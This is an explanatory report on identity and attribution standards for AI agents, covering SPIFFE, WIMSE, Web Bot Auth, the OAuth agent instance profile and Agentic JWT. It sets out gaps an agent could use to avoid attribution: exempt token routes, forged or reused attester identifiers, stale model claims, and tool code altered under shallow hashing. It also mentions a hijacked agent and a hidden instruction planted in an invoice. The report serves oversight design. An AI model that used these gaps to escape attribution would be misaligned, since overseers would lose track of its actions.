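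Administrators can mistake a check of an image's label for a check of the exact image. SPIRE has a selector called `docker:image_id`, which its maintainers expected to contain a digest. Souto reported in *Update plugin_agent_workloadattestor_docker.md* that in version 1.9.1 it contained the image's name and label instead, and a maintainer reproduced the result. An administrator who relied on the selector's name would have believed that the company checked the exact image when it checked only a label.

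SPIRE normally leaves the digest out of the credential, even when the digest is correctly configured. It uses the selectors to decide whether to issue the credential, and writes the SPIFFE ID into it. For example, if the invoice payer's entry requires a digest beginning `9c41`, the payment service receives a certificate that contains `spiffe://company.example/invoice-payer` but not the digest. The service's operator can conclude that the process met the registered conditions, but has to ask the company what those conditions were.

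The build behind a SPIFFE ID can change while the ID stays the same. If the company updates the registration entry on 15 September to require a new build, payments from before and after that date carry the same ID. During a gradual rollout, two entries might give that ID to both builds at once. An investigator therefore needs the history of the registration entries as well as the payment log, and the company that operates the agent controls that history. SPIRE's server can also keep an audit log, but it is off by default.

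Some systems put more information into the credential. Red Hat's *Zero Trust Workload Identity Manager*, the documentation for a version of SPIRE that Red Hat ships with its OpenShift platform, describes how to add further claims about a workload to its tokens. JoshVanL's *Workflow* documents a change for version 1.19 and later of Dapr, an open-source toolkit for building distributed applications. On Kubernetes, Dapr would write the names of a workload's container images into its certificate, optionally with their digests. The documentation change was still an open proposal at the time of that discussion.

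An investigator could compare a digest from a saved Dapr certificate with a copy of the image, even if the company has since changed its registration records. This information is in an optional extension, which a service can ignore just as it can ignore an unrecognized claim in a token.

### One identity for many copies

A SPIFFE ID usually identifies something closer to an agent role than an instance. If the company runs 20 copies of the invoice payer in the same namespace under the same service account, all 20 match the entry above and get the same SPIFFE ID.

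Selectors can match even more broadly. SPIFFE's Kubernetes starter guide registers a workload by the namespace "default" and the service account "default", which Kubernetes assigns to programs unless someone chooses otherwise. A company that copied this example into production could give its invoice payer, its calendar assistant and a forgotten test program the same identity, and the log would not even distinguish their roles.

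Copies on the same machine, such as two invoice payers, can share a certificate and private key as well as a name, because the helper caches a certificate for each registration entry and returns it to any process that matches. Copies on different machines have different certificates, so an investigator may be able to use a certificate's serial number to identify the machine, but not which copy on it used the certificate.

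Workload identity can distinguish simultaneous copies of one configured agent only if the operator arranges for each copy to match a separate entry. Otsuka and colleagues describe it as a way to distinguish thousands of such copies, which is true only under this condition. A program that starts a new process for every task could create an entry when each task begins and delete it when the task ends, but the program would then be naming the instances itself. Many agent platforms also handle hundreds of user sessions inside a single process, and SPIRE cannot tell those sessions apart because they are all one process to the operating system.

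A SPIFFE credential also contains no information about Alice. To act for her, the invoice payer can use the credential to identify itself to an OAuth issuer, which issues a delegation token that names them both.

### WIMSE and AIMS: the same approach for agents

SPIFFE works best inside one organization or between organizations that have agreed to trust each other's servers. The IETF's WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) working group is writing standards for workloads that interact across different systems. Its draft *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (2026) defines credentials that a workload can use only by proving that it holds the matching private key, which excludes the bearer tokens that SPIRE can issue.

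WIMSE does not require a separate identity for each copy of an agent. The IETF group's architecture draft defines a workload as software running for a specific purpose, "potentially comprising one or more running instances". An operator could follow the standard fully and still give 20 copies of an invoice-paying agent the same name.

None of the group's main documents was finished by its session at the IETF's 126th meeting. Slides from the session list the credentials draft as in last call, the final round of comments within the group, and a document on existing practices as under review by an area director, a later stage. The drafts on architecture, identifiers and signed requests were still in progress. The IETF's list of the group's documents, *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)*, also includes proposals from individual members that the group had not adopted. One is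 on applying WIMSE to AI agents. Another is on carrying remote attestation evidence inside an identity token, which would address the gap in SPIRE.

The most prominent extension to agents is the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), which Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) set out as a collection of best practices in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*. Its six authors work for Defakto Security, Amazon's cloud business, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. They treat an agent as a workload and combine existing standards instead of inventing a protocol, using WIMSE or SPIFFE to identify the agent and OAuth to control what it may do. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, which explains the thinking behind the draft, argues that the problem was how to assemble existing parts, and criticizes new proposals for agent identity that kept reinventing token formats and other parts that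 already worked.

According to SecureW2's *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates*, a vendor's summary, each agent has exactly one WIMSE identifier under the March 2026 version of the draft, and that identifier can be a SPIFFE ID. The draft also calls static API keys "an antipattern for agent identity". The one-identifier rule keeps logs consistent, because an agent cannot appear under different names at different services. But the rule does not define what counts as one agent, so if the company treats all copies of the invoice payer as a single agent, they share one identifier.

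When Otsuka and colleagues reviewed AIMS in April 2026, it was an individual submission with unfinished security sections. The WIMSE group has since adopted it and, by 9 September, had replaced it with a draft under the group's name, as the record for Kasselman and colleagues shows. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text. It is still a draft and is intended to be informational, so companies would be free to follow only the parts that suit them.

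### Agent identities from Microsoft and Google

The large cloud companies released their own systems before these drafts were finished. Microsoft introduced Entra Agent ID in 2025 as an extension of Entra, which many companies use for employee logins. A developer defines a blueprint for a kind of agent, and a company creates agent identities from it. The blueprint holds the credentials and obtains tokens for these identities, which have no passwords or keys of their own. When an agent works for a logged-in employee, the token can also name the employee.

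A company could therefore give each employee's invoice-paying agent a separate identity under one blueprint. It could then tell Alice's agent from a colleague's in its logs, but it could tell two sessions of Alice's agent apart only if it created an identity for each session. Someone who steals the blueprint's credentials may be able to obtain tokens for every agent identity created from it, and the company could not tell from the tokens alone that a thief had obtained them.

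Google Cloud began offering SPIFFE identities in the same year for agents that customers run on its Agent Engine service, and Google manages the certificates. Each identity belongs to one deployed agent, which may serve many users and sessions at once. Customers do not have to write registration entries, so the mistake with Kubernetes defaults cannot arise in the same way. The deployment's name stays the same when the developer uploads new code, so an investigator has to use Google's or the customer's records to work out which version was running.

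Both companies first released their systems as previews. The systems make it easier to separate agents from people, but neither includes a verified build hash or model version in the basic identity. The companies might be well placed to add these, since they often run the agent's program and sometimes its model.

### Web Bot Auth: signing requests to websites

SPIFFE and the cloud systems help when the receiving service belongs to the company that runs the agent or has an arrangement with it. Most websites have no such arrangement with the agents that visit them and have traditionally relied on the user-agent header, a line of text in which a program gives its name. Any program can put any name there, so a scraper can call itself ChatGPT.

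*Who verifies the verifier?* (Biometric Update, 2026) reports that about 80% of the sites DataDome tested let spoofed agent identities through. The article doesn't say how many sites DataDome tested or how it chose them, and DataDome sells bot protection, so it profits from concern about the problem. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how common the problem is across the web, though the problem itself is easy to reproduce.

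Web Bot Auth, which an IETF working group is developing, replaces the unverified name with a signature. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures, an existing IETF standard for signing parts of a web request. A signed visit works as follows:

1. The agent's operator, such as the company behind an AI assistant, creates a key pair and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its own website.
2. When the agent visits shop.example, its software signs that domain name together with the time, an expiry time and an identifier for the key.
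3. The request carries the signature and usually a header that gives the address of the operator's keys.
4. The shop, or a network such as Cloudflare that filters its traffic, fetches the public key and checks the signature, the domain name and the times.
5. The shop applies its own rule, for example to admit the agent to its catalogue but not to its checkout.

A scraper can still copy the header, but it cannot make a new signature without the operator's private key. The shop learns which operator's key signed the request, but usually nothing about the user, instance, code or model. If an operator's agent visits on behalf of Alice and 10,000 other people, the shop may see the same key for all of them. To trace a fraudulent order, the shop has to give the operator the time and address of the request and hope that the operator's logs identify the session.

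This suits a news site that wants to know whether a visitor is a search crawler or an assistant, and it protects Alice from sites tracking her through her agent. It is much less suited to payments, because the minimum signature covers the domain name but not the page, the method or the contents of the request. Someone who captures a signature could attach it to a different request to the same site before it expires, unless the site requires a value that works only once. A DPoP proof, by comparison, always covers the method and address.

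OpenAI's ChatGPT agent was one of the first to sign its requests, in July 2025. The following month, Cloudflare named it as a signed agent along with Goose, an agent from the payments company Block, and the browser services Browserbase and Anchor Browser. In October, Amazon added a preview of signing to the browser tool in its Bedrock AgentCore service. A signature from a browser service identifies the service, but does not necessarily tell the website's operator which business rented the browser or which person it was working for.

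The table compares what a receiving service normally learns from each system's basic credential.

| System | User | Agent role | Instance | Code | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIRE | no | if each role has its own entry | only if each copy has its own entry | can be a condition of issue, normally not shown | no |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | when the agent acts for a logged-in user | yes | only if each copy has its own identity | no | no |
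| Google Cloud agent identity | no | yes, as one deployed agent | no | no | no |
| Web Bot Auth | no | usually only the operator | no | no | no |

### How many agents have an identity of their own

Good adoption figures are scarce, and most come from companies that sell identity or security products. The most concrete figures are for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, the programs that expose those tools. The analysis found that 88% need credentials, 53% rely on static API keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% use OAuth. If the percentages refer to all the servers, about 2,760 use static secrets and about 440 use OAuth.

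These numbers cover servers that developers published, and an abandoned experiment counts as much as a server with a million users. They exclude private servers, which may be better or worse. Still, a developer who picks an open-source server seems far more likely to get one that uses a fixed secret than one that supports short-lived tokens.

Developers also leave such secrets in public. Ganesan cites a 2026 survey of public code on GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, 2,117 of them valid.

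Biometric Update reports that 46% of more than 1,600 technical leaders surveyed by Gravitee, a software vendor, still authenticate agents with shared API keys. The 45.6% that Otsuka and colleagues cite is so close that it may come from the same survey, so the two figures should not count as independent findings. The answers also depend on how well each respondent knows the company's systems. An executive may know about the official agent that pays invoices but not about the coding agent that an engineer runs with a personal key.

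There are no comparable counts for SPIFFE-based agents or for signed web requests. Products that support SPIFFE are easy to find. Besides Red Hat's platform, Otsuka and colleagues mention HashiCorp's Vault, a widely used store for secrets, which added SPIFFE authentication in version 1.21. But support in a product does not show how many customers have turned it on, or how many use it for AI agents.

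### NIST's position in 2026

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is considering a project to demonstrate how companies could use these standards. Its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper for the project in February 2026. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists SPIFFE and SPIRE among the candidates for the project, together with OAuth, OpenID Connect, MCP and a standard for creating and removing accounts across systems. The project is meant to produce a practical guide based on examples that NIST builds in its laboratories with commercial products.

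The paper consists mostly of questions, and several are about the gaps in the table. One is what information an agent's identity must include, and another is whether that information should be fixed or last only for a task. A fixed identity would resemble an agent role, and a task-based one would resemble an instance. Other questions are whether to tie identities to particular hardware or software and how to enforce this. None is specifically about the model.

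On attribution, Booth and colleagues want to link each agent's actions to its own identity and to a human authorization, and they ask how to make logs tamper-resistant. They also propose tracking where prompts and input data came from. For the invoice with hidden instructions, this tracking would be more useful than another identity claim, because an investigator could use it to trace the payment back to the invoice.

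NIST had firmer views by August, after receiving public comments. In *Back to the Future*, Fisher (2026) argues that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the user or system that operates them. He recommends building on SPIFFE and OAuth for company deployments and describes WIMSE as an emerging addition. Many of the bad practices he lists are decades old, including shared passwords, long-lived keys and overly broad access. He also warns that some companies give short-lived agents credentials that outlast them.

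Fisher is particularly concerned about agents on employees' own computers. Developers often run them under their personal accounts, which lets the agents act as the users. SPIRE's ordinary Unix selectors would not help much. If Alice's agent and her spreadsheet program both run under her account, checking the user alone cannot distinguish them. Fisher suggests running local agents in a restricted environment such as a container, which would limit what they can do and could also let an identity system tell them apart from the user's other programs.

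The first NIST project covers agents inside companies and excludes external agents from untrusted sources. Fisher acknowledges that consumer agents are harder, because the company receiving a request has little or no control over the agent's identity. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops standards for passwordless login, is working on agent credentials that would be tied to the agents' users, but Fisher says this work is at an early stage. He expects people to keep sharing their passwords with agents until the secure method is also easy.

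## The OAuth AI Agent Instance Profile: naming each running instance

SPIRE and Microsoft's Entra Agent ID can give each running copy of an agent its own name if the operator sets them up that way, but neither names the model. McGuinness's instance profile, a set of rules for using OAuth with AI agents, would require a separate identifier for every instance on a platform that registers for it, and would give the model a standard place in the token.

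The profile is so far one person's proposal, first published by McGuinness as an individual Internet-Draft on 4 July 2026. The draft expires on 5 January 2027 unless he updates it. There is no sign of a later version or of adoption by the IETF's OAuth working group, and he reports no implementation or trial. Details may change because much of the profile depends on a companion draft, *OAuth 2.0 Client Instance Assertion* (McGuinness, 2026), which he has since replaced with another draft.

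Telling copies of one program apart is an old problem in OAuth. The IETF draft *OAuth Client Instance Extension* (2010) addressed it almost 16 years before McGuinness's draft. The IETF OAuth group's June 2026 minutes record 32 agent-related drafts in six months, and a suggestion that the group could use WIMSE's workload identities for agents "and be done". Kumar (2026), in *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization*, also proposes a way to identify agent instances, but defines no new claims. Heather Flanagan, a consultant who follows identity standards, cautions in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) that the group may discuss a proposal without having accepted it.

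### Four claims about an instance

Under the profile, an attester signs a statement about each instance, and the instance shows this statement to the issuer when requesting a token. The attester is usually the platform's control plane, which starts, supervises and stops agents. The statement can contain four claims specific to agents.

| Claim | Required | Contents | What the receiving service gets |
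|---|---|---|---|
| `agent_instance_id` | yes | an identifier for one session, task or process | the identifier |
| `agent_platform` | no | the software that runs the agents, such as a product and its major version | the claim, if the issuer chooses to include it |
| `agent_model` | no | the main model's identifier, and optionally its version | the claim, if the issuer chooses to include it |
| `agent_runtime` | no | evidence about the environment the instance runs in | at most a summary |

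The instance identifier must be unique among all the instances that the attester vouches for, including those on other platforms, and must stay the same for the instance's lifetime. McGuinness recommends writing it as a web address in the attester's domain, so that anyone who reads a log can see who issued the identifier. He lets the platform decide whether an instance is a session, a task or a process, so an investigator still has to ask which definition the platform uses.

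The model claim doesn't use a shared list of names. If two platforms both report a model called "atlas", a payment service needs an agreement with each platform to know whether they mean the same product. McGuinness wants to register the four claim names early because others in the industry are inventing their own. For example, Nagabhushanaradhya's OpenID Connect proposal already has an `agent_instance_id`, and a service that reads both kinds of token would need the two definitions to match.

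None of the four claims specifies the agent's role. If the platform runs an invoice-paying agent and a calendar agent under one client identifier, their tokens may differ only in the instance identifier and the permissions.

### From the attester to the access token

Alice's invoice payer would get its token in these steps:

1. Alice approves the agent platform through an ordinary OAuth login.
2. The platform starts inst-7f3a and gives it a key pair.
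3. The control plane, as attester, signs a statement with the instance's identifier, its model and a digest of its public key.
4. The instance sends the statement to the issuer, with a proof that it holds the private key.
5. The issuer checks both, confirms that the platform has listed this attester as one of its own, and issues an access token bound to the same key.

The main contents of the access token would be:

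```
sub               alice
client_id         agent-platform
scope             payments.create
act.iss           attester.example
act.sub           attester.example/instances/inst-7f3a
act.sub_profile   ai_agent client_instance
act.agent_model   example-model, version 2.1
cnf               digest of the instance's public key
```

Alice is the token's subject and the instance is its actor, following the delegation pattern of token exchange. When an instance acts for itself, such as a nightly accounting job, the instance is the subject.

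Alice approved the platform as a whole and never saw the name inst-7f3a. The platform chose which instance would handle her invoices, so the token's link between Alice and inst-7f3a depends on the platform's records. If the control plane mixed up two users' sessions, a colleague's payment could carry Alice's name, and every signature would still verify.

In a blog post, *Client instances are actors not new clients*, McGuinness argues against registering each instance as a separate OAuth client, which would also tell instances apart. He prefers to keep short-lived runtime identities out of the client registry and put them in the subject and actor claims that OAuth tokens already have. A service that knows only the old client identifier can then still recognize the platform, while one that reads the actor claim can respond to a single session. If inst-7f3a starts sending payments in a loop,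 the payment service can slow that instance down and report its identifier. The platform can then end the session and the issuer can revoke its tokens, without affecting the other 4,999 sessions.

If an instance could skip the attester's statement, it would get an ordinary token that doesn't name the instance, and its actions couldn't be attributed to it. Once a platform has registered for the profile, the issuer must therefore refuse its requests for new tokens without evidence. The issuer may exempt some kinds of request that agents don't make, such as those from the control plane. These exemptions need careful control, because if an agent gained access to an exempt route, the log entry would name only the platform.

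The `ai_agent` label lets a service treat agents differently from other software, for example by asking for human confirmation before an agent deletes anything. The attester decides what counts as an agent, and the profile includes no test for it. An agent may be involved even when a token lacks the label, because the platform might classify the agent as a script or might not use the profile.

### Two routes for the evidence

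In the steps above, the attester's statement is a separate document, and the platform's published settings list the attesters that may vouch for its instances. McGuinness also allows the four claims to be included in the credential that the platform's software already uses to identify itself to the issuer. In that case, the issuer decides which attesters to trust, and the protocol gives the platform no way to limit the list.

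This affects who could have forged an identity. On the second route, a dishonest or hacked attester that the issuer trusts could create instances under a platform's name without the platform's agreement. If the payment service then complains about an instance and the platform denies any knowledge of it, the platform may be telling the truth. A thief who steals that attester's signing key could also falsify the platform's login, the instance and the model together. McGuinness suggests that platforms agree with the issuer on a list of acceptable attesters at registration, and use the separate statement if they need direct control.

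### Why the identifier does not come from a key

McGuinness forbids using the digest of an instance's public key as the instance's name, mainly because keys change. The digest would otherwise be a simple choice, since each instance already has its own key pair and the token already contains the digest.

Suppose the platform moves inst-7f3a to another machine at 14:20 and gives it a new key. Under the profile, the attester signs a new statement with the same identifier and the new key's digest, so the log continues under one name. The instance loses its refresh token, which remains tied to the old key, and has to make one extra request for a new grant. If the instance's name were the digest of its key, the payment service would treat it as a new actor after the move. The spending limits and warnings attached to the old name would no longer apply, and an investigator would find two apparently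 unrelated agents in the log.

An investigator can also learn only that two requests used the same key from a key digest, but the platform can look up its own identifier and find the session's history.

The argument came up in the OAuth group a year earlier. According to the IETF's September 2025 minutes, one participant was using long-lived keys in place of client identifiers, and another asked how that could work for systems that need both a stable name and changing keys. Long-lived keys would keep the name stable, but a thief could use a stolen key for longer.

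The payment service cannot check the attester's identifier independently, so it has to trust the attester not to give one name to two instances. With a key digest, the service can verify that whoever sent the request holds the key behind the name.

### What the payment service learns about the code

No claim in the profile gives the receiving service a build hash. The closest claim is `agent_platform`, which might name version 5 of the platform's software. Every agent on that platform could have the same value, and it would change only when the major version changed.

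More detailed evidence can go into `agent_runtime`, in a standard format called an Entity Attestation Token. The evidence might be a signed report from a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. The issuer can use the report to decide whether to grant a token, but it must not pass the report on verbatim. If the receiving service needs a measure of how strong the evidence was, McGuinness recommends sending a rough grade, in a claim that the issuer and the service define.

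His reason is privacy, since such reports reveal details of a platform's internal systems to every service its agents visit. As with SPIRE's selectors, the payment service's log may show only that an instance met the issuer's conditions, not which program it was running. An investigator has to ask the issuer for the report, and the profile doesn't require the issuer to keep it.

The claims also omit the agent's instructions. Two sessions on the same platform and model could have identical platform and model claims even if only one session's prompt includes an instruction to check every supplier's bank details.

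### Sub-agents and their parents

In McGuinness's worked example, a user, also called Alice, has an agent that works in her project tracker. The agent runs as sess-9f2c on the model atlas 7.3 and can read projects and edit issues. To summarize a long discussion, it starts a sub-agent, sess-a114, on a smaller model, scout 2.0.

The platform gives the sub-agent its own key, and the attester signs a separate statement about it. The sub-agent sends the issuer this statement together with its parent's access token. The issuer checks both, then reduces the permissions to reading projects and issues a new token. The tracker's log could record the result like this:

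```
sub=alice  scope=projects.read
  act.sub=sess-a114  act.agent_model=scout 2.0
    act.act.sub=sess-9f2c
```

The parent stays visible because the issuer copies the parent's entry from the old token into the new one and nests it inside the sub-agent's entry. The sub-agent cannot delete the parent's name without invalidating the issuer's signature. If someone had taken control of sess-9f2c and used it to start 50 sub-agents, all 50 tokens would contain its name, and an investigator could find the common source by searching for that name.

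The parent's entry in this example does not include its model, although the text below the example describes the chain as if the model were there. An investigator would need one of the parent's own tokens or the platform's records to confirm that the parent ran atlas 7.3.

The issuer may add an instance to the chain only if that instance presented evidence when it joined. This rule covers only the steps that follow the profile. If the sub-agent hands part of its work to an agent at another company with another issuer, the arrangements between the two companies determine whether the new token keeps the earlier names and how well anyone checks the new agent. McGuinness adds no rules for this case.

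Some sub-agents may never appear in a chain. The profile applies to sub-agents that need their own access tokens, but a sub-agent can also pass its request to the parent, which sends it under the parent's name. The log would then show only the parent, even if the sub-agent had chosen the payee and the amount. The chain would also be incomplete if a hacked agent got the platform to open a new session with Alice's stored approval, because the new token would not come from the parent's token.

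### Who vouches for the instance

McGuinness distinguishes three levels of assurance, according to who the attester is and what evidence it has.

| Level | Who or what supports the claims | What could still make them false |
|---|---|---|
| Platform self-attestation | the platform's own control plane | an error or lie by the platform |
| Hardware-rooted attestation | evidence from a protected area of the processor | a flaw in the hardware, or a fact the hardware cannot observe |
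| Independent attestation | a party other than the platform, such as the company that uses it | an error by that party, or poor access to the facts |

Platform self-attestation is likely to be the most common kind, since the attester is typically the control plane. It is stronger evidence than an agent's statement about itself if the control plane runs separately from the agents, because an agent that has followed a malicious instruction then cannot change its own identifier or model claim. That separation doesn't help when the platform's own conduct is in dispute. If Alice's company alleges that the platform quietly moved its sessions to a cheaper model, the model claim is only the platform's statement about itself.

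Hardware evidence could show which program was running on the platform's machine. If that program sent its questions to a model on another company's servers, the evidence could not show which model answered. An independent attester avoids the platform's conflict of interest but may know less. McGuinness gives the example of an enterprise that attests the agents it runs on somebody else's platform. The enterprise knows which employee started a session, but it may have to repeat what the platform told it about the model.

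Platforms must not present self-attestation as either of the other two levels. However, no standard claim records the level, so the payment service cannot read it from a token unless it has made its own arrangement with the issuer. McGuinness left the claim out deliberately because the level is the issuer's judgment about an attester, and he thought a standard claim would make that judgment look as authoritative as the attested facts. His worry is reasonable, but without the claim, a weakly supported token and a strongly supported one can look identical in a log.

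### Agents on a user's own computer

Many agents, such as command-line coding assistants, run on the user's computer, where the platform cannot supervise them as it does its own servers. Under the profile, the agent creates its key locally and logs in to the platform, usually with the user's account. The control plane then signs a statement that names the session and includes the key's digest.

This is also platform self-attestation, but it proves less. The platform vouches that it opened a session for somebody who logged in to Alice's account, and that this session presented this key. It does not vouch for the computer, so its statement would be the same if Alice, or malware on her machine, had altered the agent's program.

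A thief with Alice's platform login could start a new agent on a different computer and get valid evidence for it in her name. The thief would not need to steal any agent's key, because the platform would sign a statement for the thief's own key. A malicious program on Alice's computer might instead copy a running agent's key and current evidence, and act as that agent until they expire.

McGuinness recommends storing keys in protected hardware where the computer has it, and keeping the evidence short-lived. He also wants platforms to log every statement they sign for an account and limit how many they sign in a given period. If the log for Alice's account showed a session that began at 03:10 from a country she has never visited, she would have some evidence that she didn't start the agent.

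### How long a model claim can be wrong

If the platform changes the model after the attester signs, the evidence is out of date but remains valid until it expires.

For example, evidence might last 24 hours and access tokens one hour. A 24-hour lifetime is plausible when the claims travel inside the platform's existing credential, because McGuinness notes that some attesters let those credentials last for hours or days. The platform could then change the model one minute after the attester signs and keep using the old evidence.

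| Time | Event | Model in the evidence or token | Model in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | The attester signs the evidence | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Monday 09:01 | The platform changes the model | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Tuesday 08:59 | The instance uses the evidence to get a token | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Tuesday 09:58 | The instance makes a payment | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Tuesday 09:59 | The token expires | | 2.2 |

The payment service could therefore log the wrong model for almost 25 hours after the change. Fresh DPoP proofs would not reveal the error, because they show only that the instance still holds its key.

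The platform would be breaking the profile's rules here, since the attester must issue new evidence after a change of main model and before the instance gets another token. But McGuinness concedes that the issuer can't detect the violation from the messages it receives. Even if the platform followed the rule, there would be a shorter gap, because a token obtained just before the change would still name version 2.1 for up to an hour.

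Refresh tokens can make the gap much longer. An issuer may renew an access token from its stored record without asking for new evidence, which copies the old model into the new token. The error then lasts as long as the renewals continue, which could be a month. McGuinness recommends requiring new evidence at each renewal when the current model matters. In his example, evidence is valid for five minutes and access tokens for 30, so the error could last at most 35 minutes without renewals.

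The claim names only the main model configured for the instance, and short lifetimes do not solve this problem. A platform may send some operations to other models, for example when the main one is overloaded, and the claim still counts as correct. If a smaller backup model misread an invoice and added a zero to the amount, the token would name the main model, and an investigator who relied on it would test the wrong one.

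The same limits apply when a service uses the claim to control access. In McGuinness's example, the project tracker lets agents edit issues only if their model is version 7 or later. If the platform moved a session from version 7.3 to version 6, the session could keep editing until its token expired. A version 6 backup model could also edit at any time under a version 7 token.

### Reused identifiers

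The issuer also cannot tell whether an attester assigns instance identifiers properly. It can check an identifier's signature, but that signature is valid even if the attester has reused the identifier.

A careless attester might give inst-7f3a to Alice's session on Monday and to Bob's on Wednesday. If the payment service blocked inst-7f3a after a suspicious payment on Monday, Bob's agent would be blocked on Wednesday for a payment it didn't make. An investigator looking into Monday's payment might ask for the history of inst-7f3a and receive Bob's. An attester could also give one identifier to a whole pool of instances, which would bring back the problem of 5,000 sessions under one name.

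The receiving service might notice some of these errors, such as one instance identifier appearing with two users or models at the same time, though a legitimate change of model or key can look similar. McGuinness recommends that platforms list only attesters whose practices they have audited. When the attester is the platform's own control plane, the platform is auditing itself, so a payment service that depends on the identifiers has reason to ask for an outside audit.

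Even if the attester makes no mistakes, the chain records which instances were involved and does not make what they did safe.

### Linking a person's activities

A precise instance identifier also makes it easier to track the person behind the agent. Flanagan (2026) raises this concern in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, her reflections on the IETF's 127th meeting, in San Francisco, where identifying AI agents was a recurring theme. In a joint session, the OAuth and WIMSE groups discussed what a client identifier is supposed to identify. Flanagan observes that people had not always distinguished precisely between a piece of software and one running instance of it.

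A service's purpose determines which of the two it needs. If someone's agent exceeds a travel budget, the people deciding who should pay need to know which agents took part and what authority they had. A website that only offers agents a more convenient format may not need to identify them. Flanagan also points out that a service can check an agent's permission without learning who gave it.

She worries mainly that services could combine what they know. She imagines an agent looking for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets its user to a job interview without the employer finding out. No single company needs all of that information, but a shared identifier could let several of them put it together.

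The instance profile provides such an identifier. The issuer puts the same value in the token for every service, and McGuinness acknowledges that anyone who sees it can link all the requests an instance makes during its lifetime. If Alice keeps one assistant session open for six months, her pharmacy, her landlord and a recruitment site could all have the same `act.sub` in their logs.

How much this adds depends on how the token names Alice. In McGuinness's example, the subject is her email address, which would let the three companies match their records without the instance identifier. If the issuer instead gave each company a different pseudonym for her, as South and colleagues suggest, the companies could still match their records using the shared instance identifier. Changing the instance's key would not prevent this, because the profile keeps the same identifier when the key changes.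 That continuity is useful for audits, but it also makes Alice easier to track.

McGuinness's main remedy is to end an instance when its task or session ends, so that no identifier builds up a long history. He also advises platforms not to define instances so broadly that the identifier becomes a lasting pseudonym for the user across separate parts of their life. Issuers should include the platform and model claims only where a service needs them. Most of these measures are recommended rather than required, and a platform that sells a permanent personal assistant would have a commercial reason to keep its sessions open.

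The same San Francisco meeting included a session called Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT), on whether the IETF should start work on tracing what agents do. The agenda allowed no presentations of technical solutions and set aside 30 of the 90 minutes for open discussion of the proposed group's scope and charter. The architecture overview was to cover privacy and the difference between logging and auditing. One use case was auditing the text and audio that form an agent's context. Unlike an instance identifier, such records could reveal the hidden instruction in Alice's invoice, but they would also expose far more about her.

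If the platform starts a new instance for each errand, the pharmacy and the recruitment site see different identifiers, and only the platform can connect them to the same account. An investigator with a legal order could still obtain that link. The platform would have to keep records linking each instance to its user, and those records would contain the combined history that the separate identifiers hide from everyone else.

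## Agentic JWT: hashing an agent's prompt, tools and settings

McGuinness's instance profile omits an agent's instructions, so two sessions with very different prompts can have the same claims. Agentic JWT, an extension of OAuth by Abhishek Goswami, adds a configuration hash, computed from the agent's prompt, tools and model settings. A developer registers the hash with the issuer. The agent must present the same hash whenever it requests a token, and the issuer copies it into the token.

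Goswami first described the design in *Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025), a September paper with a Python prototype. He followed it on 31 December with an Internet-Draft, *Secure Intent Protocol* (Goswami, 2025). A second version (Goswami, 2026) came out in June with the same hashing rules and expires on 29 December 2026. The IETF lists the first version as an individual submission with no working group behind it. Goswami has also applied for a US patent on the mechanism. Neither the paper nor the draft reports any use outside the prototype.

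### From registration to token

If Alice's company ran its invoice payer under Agentic JWT, the developer would register it first:

1. The developer's software collects the agent's identifier, system prompt, tool definitions and settings. The settings can include the model's name and its temperature, which controls how much its output varies.
2. It computes a SHA-256 hash of this configuration and sends the issuer the whole configuration, with a public key for the agent.
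3. The issuer computes the hash again and checks that the two agree.
4. The issuer confirms that no registered agent already has this hash. It then stores the hash under the agent's identifier, together with a registration identifier that includes the time.

The agent can then ask for tokens:

1. A small library inside the agent's own program, which Goswami calls a shim, recomputes the hash from the configuration the agent is using.
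2. The shim sends the issuer this hash, the agent's identifier, the permissions it wants and the name of the receiving service. The request must also include a credential for the application as a whole, such as an ordinary OAuth token.
3. The issuer finds the agent's latest registration and compares the two hashes. If they differ, it refuses the request and should log the mismatch.
4. If they match, the issuer signs a token that normally lasts 300 seconds.

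The main contents of the token would be:

```
sub                           invoice-payer
aud                           payments.example
scope                         payments.create
cnf                           the agent's public key
agent_proof.agent_checksum    sha256:4be0…91d7
agent_proof.registration_id   reg_invoice-payer_1789000000
```

The token doesn't name Alice. Its subject is the agent, and none of the other claims defined in Goswami's draft identifies a user. He calls it an "intent token", but the intent is a workflow that the developer registered in advance, and the token doesn't contain Alice's request. An investigator would need the application's records to connect the payment to her.

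The token doesn't identify a running instance either. The public key belongs to the registration, so 20 copies of the invoice payer have to share one key and one name. The copies can't register separately under that name with their own keys, because the issuer would reject the second as a duplicate. The model's name is only an input to the hash, so the payment service can't read it from the token.

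The duplicate check is meant to stop one agent from impersonating another, but an impostor can pass it by copying the prompt and tools and registering under a new identifier, because the identifier is part of the hashed data. The check may also block honest developers. If the company goes back to last month's prompt after a bad update and the issuer still has the old registration, the rule, read literally, would make the issuer reject the old hash as a duplicate.

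Gradual updates are also difficult. The issuer accepts only the latest registration, so once the developer registers a new prompt, copies that still run the old one can't get new tokens.

### Which changes alter the hash

A tool has a description that the model reads and code that runs when the tool is called. Under shallow hashing, the default, the configuration hash covers the tool's name, description and parameters. Deep hashing adds the tool's source code. Developers can choose deep hashing for individual tools, but issuers and clients don't have to support it.

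Suppose the invoice payer's prompt says "Check the supplier's bank details before every payment". If somebody changes "before" to "after", the hash changes and the issuer refuses the next token request.

Suppose the prompt stays the same, but somebody rewrites the body of the `pay_invoice` tool so that it sends every payment to a thief's account. The tool's name, description and parameters haven't changed, so the shallow hash hasn't either, and the issuer would keep granting the agent tokens. Deep hashing would detect the change.

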